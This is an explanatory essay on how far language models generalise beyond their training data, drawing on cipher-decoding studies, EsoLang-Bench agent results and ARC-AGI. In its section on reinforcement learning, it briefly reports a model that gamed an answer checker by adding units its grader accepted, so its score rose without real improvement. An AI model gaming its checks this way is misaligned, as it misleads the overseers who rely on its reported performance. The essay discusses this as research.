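In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran several of the same tests on an early version. Its accuracy on rot-13 was far higher than GPT-4's, but it still fell from 92% on the most probable sentences to 47% on the least probable, a gap of 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4.

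The rarity of the shift mattered much less. On probable sentences, o1 decoded the rare shift of 12 about as accurately as the common shift of 13. It was less accurate on the rare shift only when the sentences were less probable. But it used far more tokens on the rare shift even where its accuracy was the same, so the rare shift was still harder for it in some sense.

Writing out the steps helps here because each step, such as "move Q back 12 places", is a small piece of counting that doesn't depend on the rest of the message. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o decoded a message correctly when it listed every letter, but encoded one incorrectly when it wrote only the result.

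Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, give the best later figures on rare shifts. They tested models on all 25 shifts, using coded seven-letter words and only a short description of the task. Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words and GPT-4o 79.5%, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% at its highest effort setting. With 25 words per shift, o3-mini made 10 errors in 625 words. Even if all 10 fell on the 22 rare shifts, it would have decoded 98.2% of the words in those shifts, so the rare-shift effect had practically disappeared for this model.

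But every word came from the most probable fifth of a word list, so the test can't show whether improbable answers are still harder. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of McCoy and colleagues' original comparison with 2026 models. In an informal test described in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026), even chat models' fast modes could read a message in rot-13, which is the easy case.

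Harder tasks suggest that familiar text still influenced the models of 2025 to some extent. Rashid (2026) gave GPT-5.1 text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French with each letter replaced by a fixed but arbitrary substitute. The model failed to undo the cipher and kept guessing that the original language was English. This task is much harder than undoing a shift cipher, since the 26 letters of the English alphabet alone allow about 4 × 10²⁶ arbitrary substitutions and only 25 shifts, and many people would fail too. Still, a model relying on its prior would be expected to guess English. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) tested whether models could reason in coded text, which is harder than decoding it. The models reasoned accurately in well-known ciphers such as rot-13, and their ability in other ciphers correlated with how common each one was in pretraining data.

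The effect also appears in ordinary puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models were nearly perfect on well-known logic puzzles but did much worse than people once someone altered the details, often because they gave the solution to the original. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, reported that reasoning models tended to fail even when the change made a famous puzzle trivial. The familiar answer is the probable one here, as "own" was in GPT-4's answer.

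An agent can avoid much of this by writing a program to do the decoding, since a program shifts the letters of an improbable sentence as reliably as any others. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better when it used code. By July 2026, agents were working on far harder ciphers. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five frontier models broke 65% to 86% of the first tier of tasks, but only 4% to 9% of the full-strength versions of the second tier.

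### Form, meaning and stochastic parrots

The best-known argument that text prediction has a fixed limit comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published before GPT-4 was released. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the connection between those forms and what a speaker intends to convey. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words with the world.

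They illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

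*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, is mostly about the costs and biases of large language models. Its title comes from a description of such a model as a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data according to probability, without reference to meaning.

If this view is right, a model should write fluently on familiar material and break down on anything its stored patterns don't cover. GPT-4's answer from *Hamlet* and its 2% score on ciphers with a shift of 2 both fit this very well.

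But the argument about meaning doesn't support that expectation for ciphers. Decoding a shift cipher turns one string of letters into another, and the decoder doesn't need to know what either refers to. Even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning, a system trained only on form could master every shift. Calling the model a parrot is a further claim about how it produces its output, and needs its own evidence.

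Some evidence counts against the claim that language models only predict text. *Base64Bench*, which tests models on Base64, a standard code for writing computer data as text, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded strings of about 130 random characters without error 58% of the time. If errors were independent, that would require an accuracy of about 99.6% per character. The model could not have memorised these random strings or guessed them from which text is likely, so it must have learned something like the conversion rule.

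Bender and Koller also made a more specific prediction, which soon failed. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got poor continuations and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3, from the same year, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few worked examples. Their argument is therefore a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. GPT-3's success doesn't settle whether it understood numbers, and McCoy and colleagues deliberately take no position on that question for language models in general.

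### Sutskever's argument from good prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same training goal, arguing in 2023 interviews that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. He gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the criminal. A reader has to have followed the plot to predict the name. He also suggested that a good enough predictor might extrapolate to how an exceptionally wise and capable person would act, even if no such person existed.

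This leads us to expect much better performance outside the training data. People who shift each letter by 12 places follow the same procedure as people who shift each letter by 13, so a predictor that had learned the procedure would need only the size of the shift to apply it.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* offers some theoretical support for part of this. It argues that a next-token predictor's internal representations correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything in the past that helps predict what comes next. In some settings, such a summary is a probability distribution over the hidden causes of the text, and the researchers looked for this information inside trained models.

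The weak point in the argument is the phrase "well enough". Training lowers the average penalty over all the text, and rare material hardly affects that average. Suppose one token in a billion is in text encoded with a shift of 12, and a model that can't decode it receives an extra penalty of 5 on each such token. Learning the shift would lower the average penalty by only 0.000000005, and almost any other improvement would lower it more. The argument may hold in the limit of perfect prediction, but a real model can predict text very well overall and still lack the procedure behind a rare kind of text, as GPT-4 did.

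A model that predicts almost perfectly may not have learned the process we expect. The planetary-orbit models predicted positions almost perfectly without following Newton's law of gravitation. Similarly, a network could learn separate letter tables for cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which would predict most coded text on the internet without giving it the general rule for shifting letters.

### Training goals and learned mechanisms

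Both arguments go from what training rewards to what the network must be doing inside. But training scores only the network's outputs, so any mechanism that predicts the training data well gets a good score, whether it is a lookup table, a general procedure or a mixture of the two.

*Against LLM Reductionism*, an online essay, argues against the view that language models only memorise or learn shallow patterns. It cites small transformers that learned fully general algorithms for modular and binary addition. The small models trained on letter strings learned fixed templates instead, so training a model to predict can produce either general algorithms or fixed templates.

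GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 both learned mainly by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text, but they performed differently on the ciphers. McCoy and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that GPT-4 failed on every rare shift, while Claude 3 decoded some of them well. They take this as a sign that Claude 3 uses a more general strategy, though it still did best at a shift of 13. Someone reasoning only from the training goal would have expected the two models to do equally well on rare shifts.

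We can't make definite predictions from this view alone about how a model will behave outside its training data. People can also misuse it by treating the possibility that a predictor learned the general rule as evidence that it did, or by dismissing the training goal as irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues used that goal to predict failures that most other tests would have missed. They compare the models' weaknesses to human back pain, which some biologists attribute to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for four legs. That history explains where problems are likely to occur, but it doesn't prevent people from walking.

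I find the claim that a model only predicts text most useful as a source of guesses about where the model will fail, each of which needs a test.

### Reinforcement learning on checked answers

The claim also no longer accurately describes how most recent models are trained. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025, most new language models routinely reason step by step. Developers typically train this behaviour by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

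*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses the simplest form of reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

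In the owl example, "own" is more likely in ordinary text because people often write "their own". A checker gives 1 for "owl" and 0 for "own", however odd the sentence is. Training on checked problems therefore no longer rewards a model for preferring the probable answer.

After pretraining, the model's token probabilities estimate how often text continues in a certain way. After reinforcement learning, the model still draws each token from predicted probabilities, but these also depend on how often a continuation leads to a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes a reasoning model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An action may be a token, a step in a proof or a call to a tool. "Predicts the next word" still describes how the model produces its output, but prediction is no longer the whole goal of training.

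This also weakens the premise of the argument about form. A program that runs the model's code and reports whether it worked supplies information that wasn't in the text, though this feedback is very different from encountering a bear on a beach.

Pretraining still matters a great deal because it determines which attempts the model makes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly changed which token the model chose at a few critical points and left most of the output distribution unchanged. That may be why o1 did much better than GPT-4 but still did worse on improbable sentences than on probable ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this bias could enter while o1 writes its chain of thought, or when it chooses between possible answers and the more ordinary one looks more plausible.

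Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a puzzle world where they knew both the prior and the right answer exactly. They first trained small models on games in which a familiar rule sometimes stopped working. The models hedged between the old rule and the new evidence just as the players in those games had. Reinforcement learning then turned the hedging into firm decisions in whichever direction the reward favoured.

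When the right action was rare, the model in each training run either learned it everywhere or never learned it. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success, and the odds of learning the action were even when that number was about 35. If an action succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, so even odds require about 2,200 groups. At one in 100,000, they require about 220,000. These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold changed with the training settings, so the figure of 35 won't carry over directly to a commercial model.

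Reinforcement learning is well suited to rare shifts. A pretrained model can already move single letters along the alphabet, so some of its attempts will succeed and training can make that procedure reliable. Reinforcement learning is much less suited to problems that need an idea the model almost never produces. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that rewarding a success on a hard mathematics problem taught the model to solve that problem but not similar ones. Giving it a teacher's solutions raised its success rate on the same problems from 12% to 59%, but again did not help with similar ones. The habit of finishing an answer, which every problem requires, did carry over.

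Neither next-token prediction nor a reward for correct answers determines the mechanism a model learns. In one experiment in *What Outcome RL Buys*, a model rewarded for setting up problems learned to add units to its answers because the answer-matching program accepted them. Its score rose with no real improvement in its mathematics.

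## Writing programs in languages that are rare in the training data

Writing a program in a rare programming language is like decoding a rare cipher, but on a larger scale. The procedures, such as counting, sorting and repeating a step, are the same as in Python, which language models handle very well. But the notation and the way the program has to store its numbers are unfamiliar.

In March, Sharma and Chopra (2026) reported in *EsoLang-Bench* that leading models working without tools solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of five rare languages. On the benchmark's web page, they concluded that models write code by relying on memorised training data instead of genuine reasoning. In June, however, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave agents the same problems in four of the five languages,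 and the best agent solved 99.7% of them.

### A small Brainfuck program

The five languages are esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments and hardly anyone uses for work. The best known is Brainfuck, which Urban Müller created in 1993. Its memory is a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has only eight commands, and this program uses all of them:

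`,>,[<+>-]<.`

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `,` | Read one character and store its code number in the current cell |
| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `,` | Read the next character into this cell |
| `[` | Start a loop, or skip it if the current cell is 0 |
| `<+>-` | Go left, add 1, go right, subtract 1 |
| `]` | Repeat the loop unless the current cell is 0 |
| `<` | Move back to the left-hand cell |
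| `.` | Print the character whose code number is in the cell |

The loop moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time, so the program adds two numbers, but they are character codes, not the numbers in the input. If the input is "5 7", the program reads the character 5, whose code is 53, and the space after it, whose code is 32. It then prints the character with code 85, which is the letter U.

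Sharma and Chopra present this program as a model's failed first attempt at adding two integers, a task that takes one line in Python. A correct version has to skip the space, convert the codes to digits and print 12 as two separate characters. It also has to handle negative numbers and sums above 255, because a cell that goes past 255 starts again at 0.

### Eighty problems in five languages

EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems in four levels of 20. The easiest level includes adding two integers and reversing a string, and the harder levels include counting prime numbers and converting Roman numerals. Each problem has six tests, which a model doesn't see if it answers in a single attempt. A program must produce exactly the right output on all six.

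Besides Brainfuck, the languages are:

- Befunge-98, where the program is a grid of characters and the computer can move through it in four directions.
- Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code.
- Unlambda, which has no variables and builds everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare, where a program looks like a play and its characters do arithmetic by complimenting or insulting each other.

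The benchmark uses a language's rarity as a proxy for being outside the training data. In May, Sharma and Chopra counted the public projects tagged with each language on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Python had between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many projects as each of the five languages, and Whitespace had only 125 projects.

These ratios are rough because tagging is optional. For the June study, Sharma and colleagues instead counted files in a public collection of code. Brainfuck files were about 100,000 times rarer than Python files, and Shakespeare files were about 10 million times rarer. Because public counts only approximate private training data, they do not formally claim that the languages lie outside the training distribution.

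Sharma and Chopra also set the problems in Python to check that the problems were easy enough. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79 each. The best score in the esoteric languages was 9 out of 80, or 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in any of the five esoteric languages.

The model got that best score when it could revise its program up to five times. After each attempt it received the test inputs, the expected outputs and its own program's outputs. Even with the tests revealed, it failed 71 of the 80 problems.

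Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. An abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* interprets this to mean that examples mostly activate what a model already knows and don't teach it anything new. The result is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because 12 of the 25 combinations of model and language scored zero with or without the examples, which kept the average change small. On Befunge-98, the top OpenAI model solved 2 problems without the examples and 7 with them.

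It is also unclear which model earned these scores. Sharma and Chopra attributed them to GPT-5.2 in the March version and to GPT-5.4 in the May revision. The two models' scores on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 are identical in all four settings that both versions list, which would be a remarkable coincidence, especially since the researchers also changed how randomly the models chose their words. The scores are probably best read as describing the models of early 2026 in general, and they are poor evidence about GPT-5.4 in particular.

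### Invalid syntax and wrong logic

The models failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck, 55% to 65% of attempts ran but gave the wrong output, and only 12% to 20% had invalid syntax. In Unlambda, 88% to 95% of attempts were invalid, and in Whitespace all of them were.

Sharma and Chopra attribute this to how much of each language the model saw in training. A model that has seen a moderate amount of a language can write valid code in it but can't reliably make the code do what it should. A model that has seen even less of the language can't write valid code in it at all.

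Whitespace is a doubtful test because a model could fail it without misunderstanding anything. Models failed because they kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The researchers had first suspected that models couldn't produce exact runs of spaces and tabs, since tokenizers sometimes merge or drop them, but later found that the tokenizers could reproduce a correct program exactly.

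The language's rules treat visible characters as comments, but the benchmark's interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected them. An interpreter that accepted them might not have helped much, because it would still have treated the spaces between the English words as commands.

The three worked examples in the prompt make the zero on Whitespace even stranger. According to the revised paper's appendix, they were solutions to three of the 80 benchmark problems, including one that prints "Hello World". If those three problems counted towards the score, the models failed to copy programs that were already in the prompt. A strong tendency to surround code with visible text explains this better than a lack of reasoning ability does.

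### Agents that could test their programs

The June study tested the models in a setting much closer to how programmers work. Each agent had its own folder, where it could create and edit files, and it could run programs as often as it liked on inputs it made up. It worked through the 80 problems in order and could submit up to three programs for each. A submission had to pass all six tests, and the agent never saw their inputs or expected outputs. Files stayed in the folder, so the agent could reuse what it had written for earlier problems.

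Sharma and colleagues left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the share of problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
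| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The researchers ran each combination of agent and language three times, and the number of problems a combination solved never varied by more than two between its runs.

A score on familiar code would not have predicted these differences. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from popular Python projects, all six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8% there, less than three points behind Opus 4.6, but trails it by more than 75 points on the esoteric languages.

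Tools alone don't explain the improvement since March. Sharma and Chopra had already tested two agents that could run their own code, and the agents solved 13.8% and 12.5% of the Brainfuck problems. Those agents used slightly older models, GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. The June study changed both the models and the working conditions, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The instructions may have changed too. The June prompt for Shakespeare includes a warning that lines such as "You are 72" are invalid, but Sharma and Chopra's revised paper has that exact line in a sample solution described as verified. The Shakespeare scores, at most 2.5% before and up to 100% in June, may therefore not be directly comparable.

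Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results. The benchmark's problems and tests are public, but Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in early March, around the time the benchmark first appeared.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The two strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck directly. They wrote a Python program that printed a Brainfuck program, then ran the result and fixed the Python when something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and the agents did it without any suggestion in the prompt.

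Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, and the longest had 115 characters. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it directly wrote a 1,884-character program that failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a small Python library and used it to generate a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed all six hidden tests. It kept using the library for later problems.

The library helps because it keeps track of the pointer. If the pointer is at cell 2, the agent can set cell 5 to zero by writing something like `zero(5)` in Python. The library calculates that the pointer has to move three cells to the right and adds `>>>[-]` to the Brainfuck program, where `[-]` subtracts 1 until the cell reaches zero. Someone writing by hand has to keep track of every position, and one wrong step breaks everything after it.

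The library also handled large numbers by storing each one as a row of decimal digits, one per cell, so 999 + 1 became three additions with a carry, as on paper. Opus could then combine such parts. In a separate recorded session with slightly looser rules, it needed the least common multiple of two numbers and planned to reuse its code for the greatest common divisor. For 12 and 18, the greatest common divisor is 6, so the least common multiple is 12 ÷ 6 × 18 = 36.

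The researchers forbade this strategy to find out how much it mattered. Opus then solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Scores on Befunge-98 also fell sharply, while those on Whitespace and Shakespeare barely changed. The strategy also worked when the generator was in a language other than Python. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

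The ban may make the strategy look slightly more important than it was. To enforce it, the researchers stopped the agents from running ordinary commands on the computer, which could have helped in other ways, such as producing test cases. But most of the drop very likely comes from the missing generators, since the same restriction hardly affected performance in the other two languages.

Only 20 of the 80 problems are at the easiest level, so an agent that solved 27 or 29 under the ban must have solved at least 7 or 9 harder ones by writing Brainfuck directly. About three months earlier, in March, no model had solved any of the harder problems, which Sharma and Chopra described as a sign of fundamental limitations.

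The Whitespace results are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues say on their web page that the agents solved the problems without building a generator, but according to the paper's appendix, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program to produce Whitespace code before it attempted the first problem. If the appendix is right, it's odd that the ban had so little effect in Whitespace.

### Advice and working code

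Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of this effective strategy by giving three of them written advice drawn from Opus's work. The advice was to write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck, store numbers as decimal digits, test many kinds of input, and fix errors in the generator instead of in the Brainfuck.

In another run, the agents received the same advice plus a small library of working code, taken mainly from Opus. The Brainfuck library had code for tracking cells, doing decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, but no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

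| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had without it. So Sonnet could use the strategy but couldn't build the parts it needed. Haiku couldn't use the parts even when it had them.

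The library provided code for reading, adding and printing numbers, which is the hardest part of many of these problems, so an agent with the library had mostly Python left to write. The Befunge-98 result is more surprising, because the library there was only a small simulator for running Befunge programs. The agents could already run such programs as often as they wanted, so it isn't clear why a simulator of their own helped GPT-5.4 mini so much.

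More testing didn't make up for a missing strategy. As the number of test runs allowed per problem rose from three to unlimited, Opus improved steadily in both languages, while Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck. Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Opus solved all of the first 20 problems in both languages with fewer tokens than Sonnet, because its library reduced the number of tokens it needed for each further problem.

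### Whether the agents generalised

This can be read as strong generalisation. The agents received a short description of a language they had seen little of, found a way to work in it without being told how, and solved nearly everything.

On another reading, the models turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. They did nearly all the difficult thinking in Python. The only Brainfuck they needed was a handful of short fragments for jobs like clearing, moving and copying a cell, and the prompt supplied those three. The idea of a program that writes programs is also familiar, since every compiler is one and textbooks on compilers are surely in the training data.

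Both readings fit the evidence, and Sharma and colleagues more or less combine them. They take generalising in this setting to mean reorganising an unfamiliar problem into a form the agent can solve. People often do this too. A good programmer who had to write 80 Brainfuck programs would probably write a generator after the first few. The distinction between the two readings doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working program.

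The agents' success is good evidence about how they would do on other tasks with known rules and quick, reliable tests, but much weaker evidence about tasks without them. The conversion worked because Brainfuck's complete rules fit on one page and an interpreter shows immediately and exactly what a program does, so an agent can be wrong twenty times with almost no consequence. A model that has to forecast a hurricane stronger than any on record cannot test its forecasts this way.

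GPT-5.4 scored 79 out of 80 as an agent with Python, but its score of 29 out of 80 comes closer to measuring how well the model itself has learned to write Brainfuck.

### Rare languages and hard languages

One objection to the benchmark is that these languages are hard for everyone. Müller designed Brainfuck to have the smallest possible compiler, not to be readable. Most professional programmers would also do badly on a first attempt at it, but that wouldn't show that they had merely memorised Python.

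Sharma and Chopra report in the appendix to their revised paper that one of them solved most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation the models received. This shows that the problems are solvable from the documentation. But they did not test other people, and they make no claim about how a typical programmer would do.

They also argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain leading models' single-digit scores, because AI systems had already solved far harder problems than reversing a string. AI systems had reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and one had found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 56 years earlier required.

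This argument isn't convincing, because problems can be difficult in different ways. An Olympiad problem needs a clever idea, while a Brainfuck program needs thousands of small steps without a mistake, which language models do badly when they write everything in one go. Sharma and Chopra themselves cite a study in which models recognised a certain type of function almost perfectly when the function had 2 layers, but scored only about 0.2 out of 1 when it had 100. They reply that this decline was gradual, whereas their own results dropped suddenly to zero.

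The June scores allow a better check, and they suggest that scarcity is not the main obstacle for agents. Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages, with about ten times as many public files as Whitespace or Befunge-98 and a hundred times as many as Shakespeare. Yet the six agents together solved only 35% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 48% in both Befunge-98 and Shakespeare and 84% in Whitespace.

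The likely reason is that Whitespace is a fairly ordinary language apart from its syntax. It has single commands for reading and printing a whole number, so adding two integers takes only a few instructions. The hard part is typing the code, which an agent can leave to a script. Brainfuck is easy to type, but it has no command for numbers longer than one cell.

A language's scarcity in the training data and its difficulty both seem to matter, but in different settings. A model that has to write a program in one go needs to know the syntax already, and models did worst in the rarest languages in that setting. An agent with an interpreter can learn the syntax as it goes, so the remaining difficulty is how laborious the language is to use.

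Researchers would need a new language to properly separate the effects of scarcity from those of complex syntax. Sharma and Chopra suggest creating a small artificial one and varying how much of it a model sees in training while keeping its syntax equally complex. They accept that without such an experiment they can't prove that scarcity caused the low scores, a more careful position than the one they took in March.

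### Newer models and languages with practical uses

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems in the June study, so a better model could hardly score higher in those four languages. Sharma and Chopra planned to update the benchmark every six months from November 2026, adding at least 40 new private problems each time. They also listed possible new languages, including Malbolge and Piet. New problems of the same kind probably won't be hard for an agent that already has a working generator, but a new language might be, at least until the agent has built the parts for it.

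Esoteric languages also vary in how strange they are. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on four others, Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815, and compared ordinary prompting with coding agents. It described the models' generalisation to such languages as poor, and Sharma and Chopra reached the same conclusion a few months later.

There is less evidence about rare languages that have practical uses. Sharma and Chopra point out that leading models remain accurate in Rust and other languages that are less common than Python but still have plenty of public code. A moderate shortage of training data therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy.

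Languages that barely exist in public are more worrying. Many companies have their own small languages, configuration formats and programming tools, which an agent has to learn while working there. Sharma and colleagues chose esoteric languages partly as a public substitute for these. They cite two 2025 evaluations by Convex, a company that makes a platform for building apps, in which coding models broke rules specific to that platform.

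A company's internal language is usually much more sensible than Brainfuck, so it should be easier for an agent to use. But its documentation may be incomplete, and a mistake may show up only when the whole system runs, so the agent may get slower and vaguer feedback than a Brainfuck interpreter gives. If the helper-library result carries over, working code to build on would help the company's agents more than a page of written guidelines, but none of these studies tested this on a real internal language.

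## ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to be unfamiliar

In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles designed to test AI. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. AI systems did badly on the puzzles for five years. By December 2026, leading systems had scored above 90% on the first two versions of the benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI, and one had scored 100% on the third. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement comes from generalisation and how much from training on similar puzzles.

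### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same skill is much weaker evidence that a machine is good at learning, because its developers can raise its skill as much as they want by adding training data or built-in knowledge of the game.

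Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard of chess, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 10 million. They would score the same on a test of chess skill, but on Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent, at least if it learns other games as quickly as it learned chess.

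To make comparisons with people fair, the puzzles rely only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate in humans, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry. But an ARC score covers only part of the definition, because it measures how many puzzles a system solved from a few examples each, not how many similar puzzles it had trained on beforehand.

### A puzzle with three coloured rows

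A puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a public puzzle that uses 3 × 3 grids with one grey cell in each row. The table shows two example pairs and a test with that kind of rule. For each row, it gives the position of the grey cell and the colour of the whole row in the output.

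| Row | Example 1 | Example 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | right → green | left → red | right → ? |
| Middle | centre → yellow | centre → yellow | left → ? |
| Bottom | left → red | left → red | centre → ? |

The position of the grey cell determines the colour, with red for left, yellow for centre and green for right. The answer is therefore green, red, yellow.

Someone who saw only the first example could reasonably conclude that the top row is always green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. They could also conclude that the colour starts as green at the top and changes to yellow, then red, each time the grey cell appears in a new column. Both rules give the wrong answer to the test, but the second example excludes them because its top row is red.

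Some wrong rules fit every example. One program for generating extra puzzles of this kind uses grids of varying width, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the odd cell. On 3 × 3 grids this rule is the same as the original, so a solver could not distinguish the two from any number of 3 × 3 examples. Beger and colleagues note that a solver would have little reason to think of the broader rule. Like any learner outside its data, the solver has to rely on its inductive bias, and the puzzles favour solvers whose bias is like ours.

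### Two versions with coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet's original set is now called, uses grids of up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. Its designers tried to make every puzzle different from the others and from anything on the web, and kept some hidden for official scoring. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. An earlier study recorded at least one wrong human answer to 374 of the 400 public training puzzles.

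Scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. OpenAI's reasoning models then made much faster progress.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. People need about five minutes for each one. Tests with more than 400 untrained people established that every puzzle was solvable, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

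The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system called Fields Model. The team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Commercial models had reached similar scores a few months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, in line with the previous best scores, so neither version has much room left to separate the leading models.

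### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by playing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The foundation did more this time to keep the games unfamiliar. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the designers chose different mechanics for the 110 hidden ones. They also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

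Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with these people. It scores (h/a)² for each level it finishes, where h is the number of actions the reference player took and a is the number the model took. A model that needs 20 actions where the reference player needed 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game, so a model that matched the reference player on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%.

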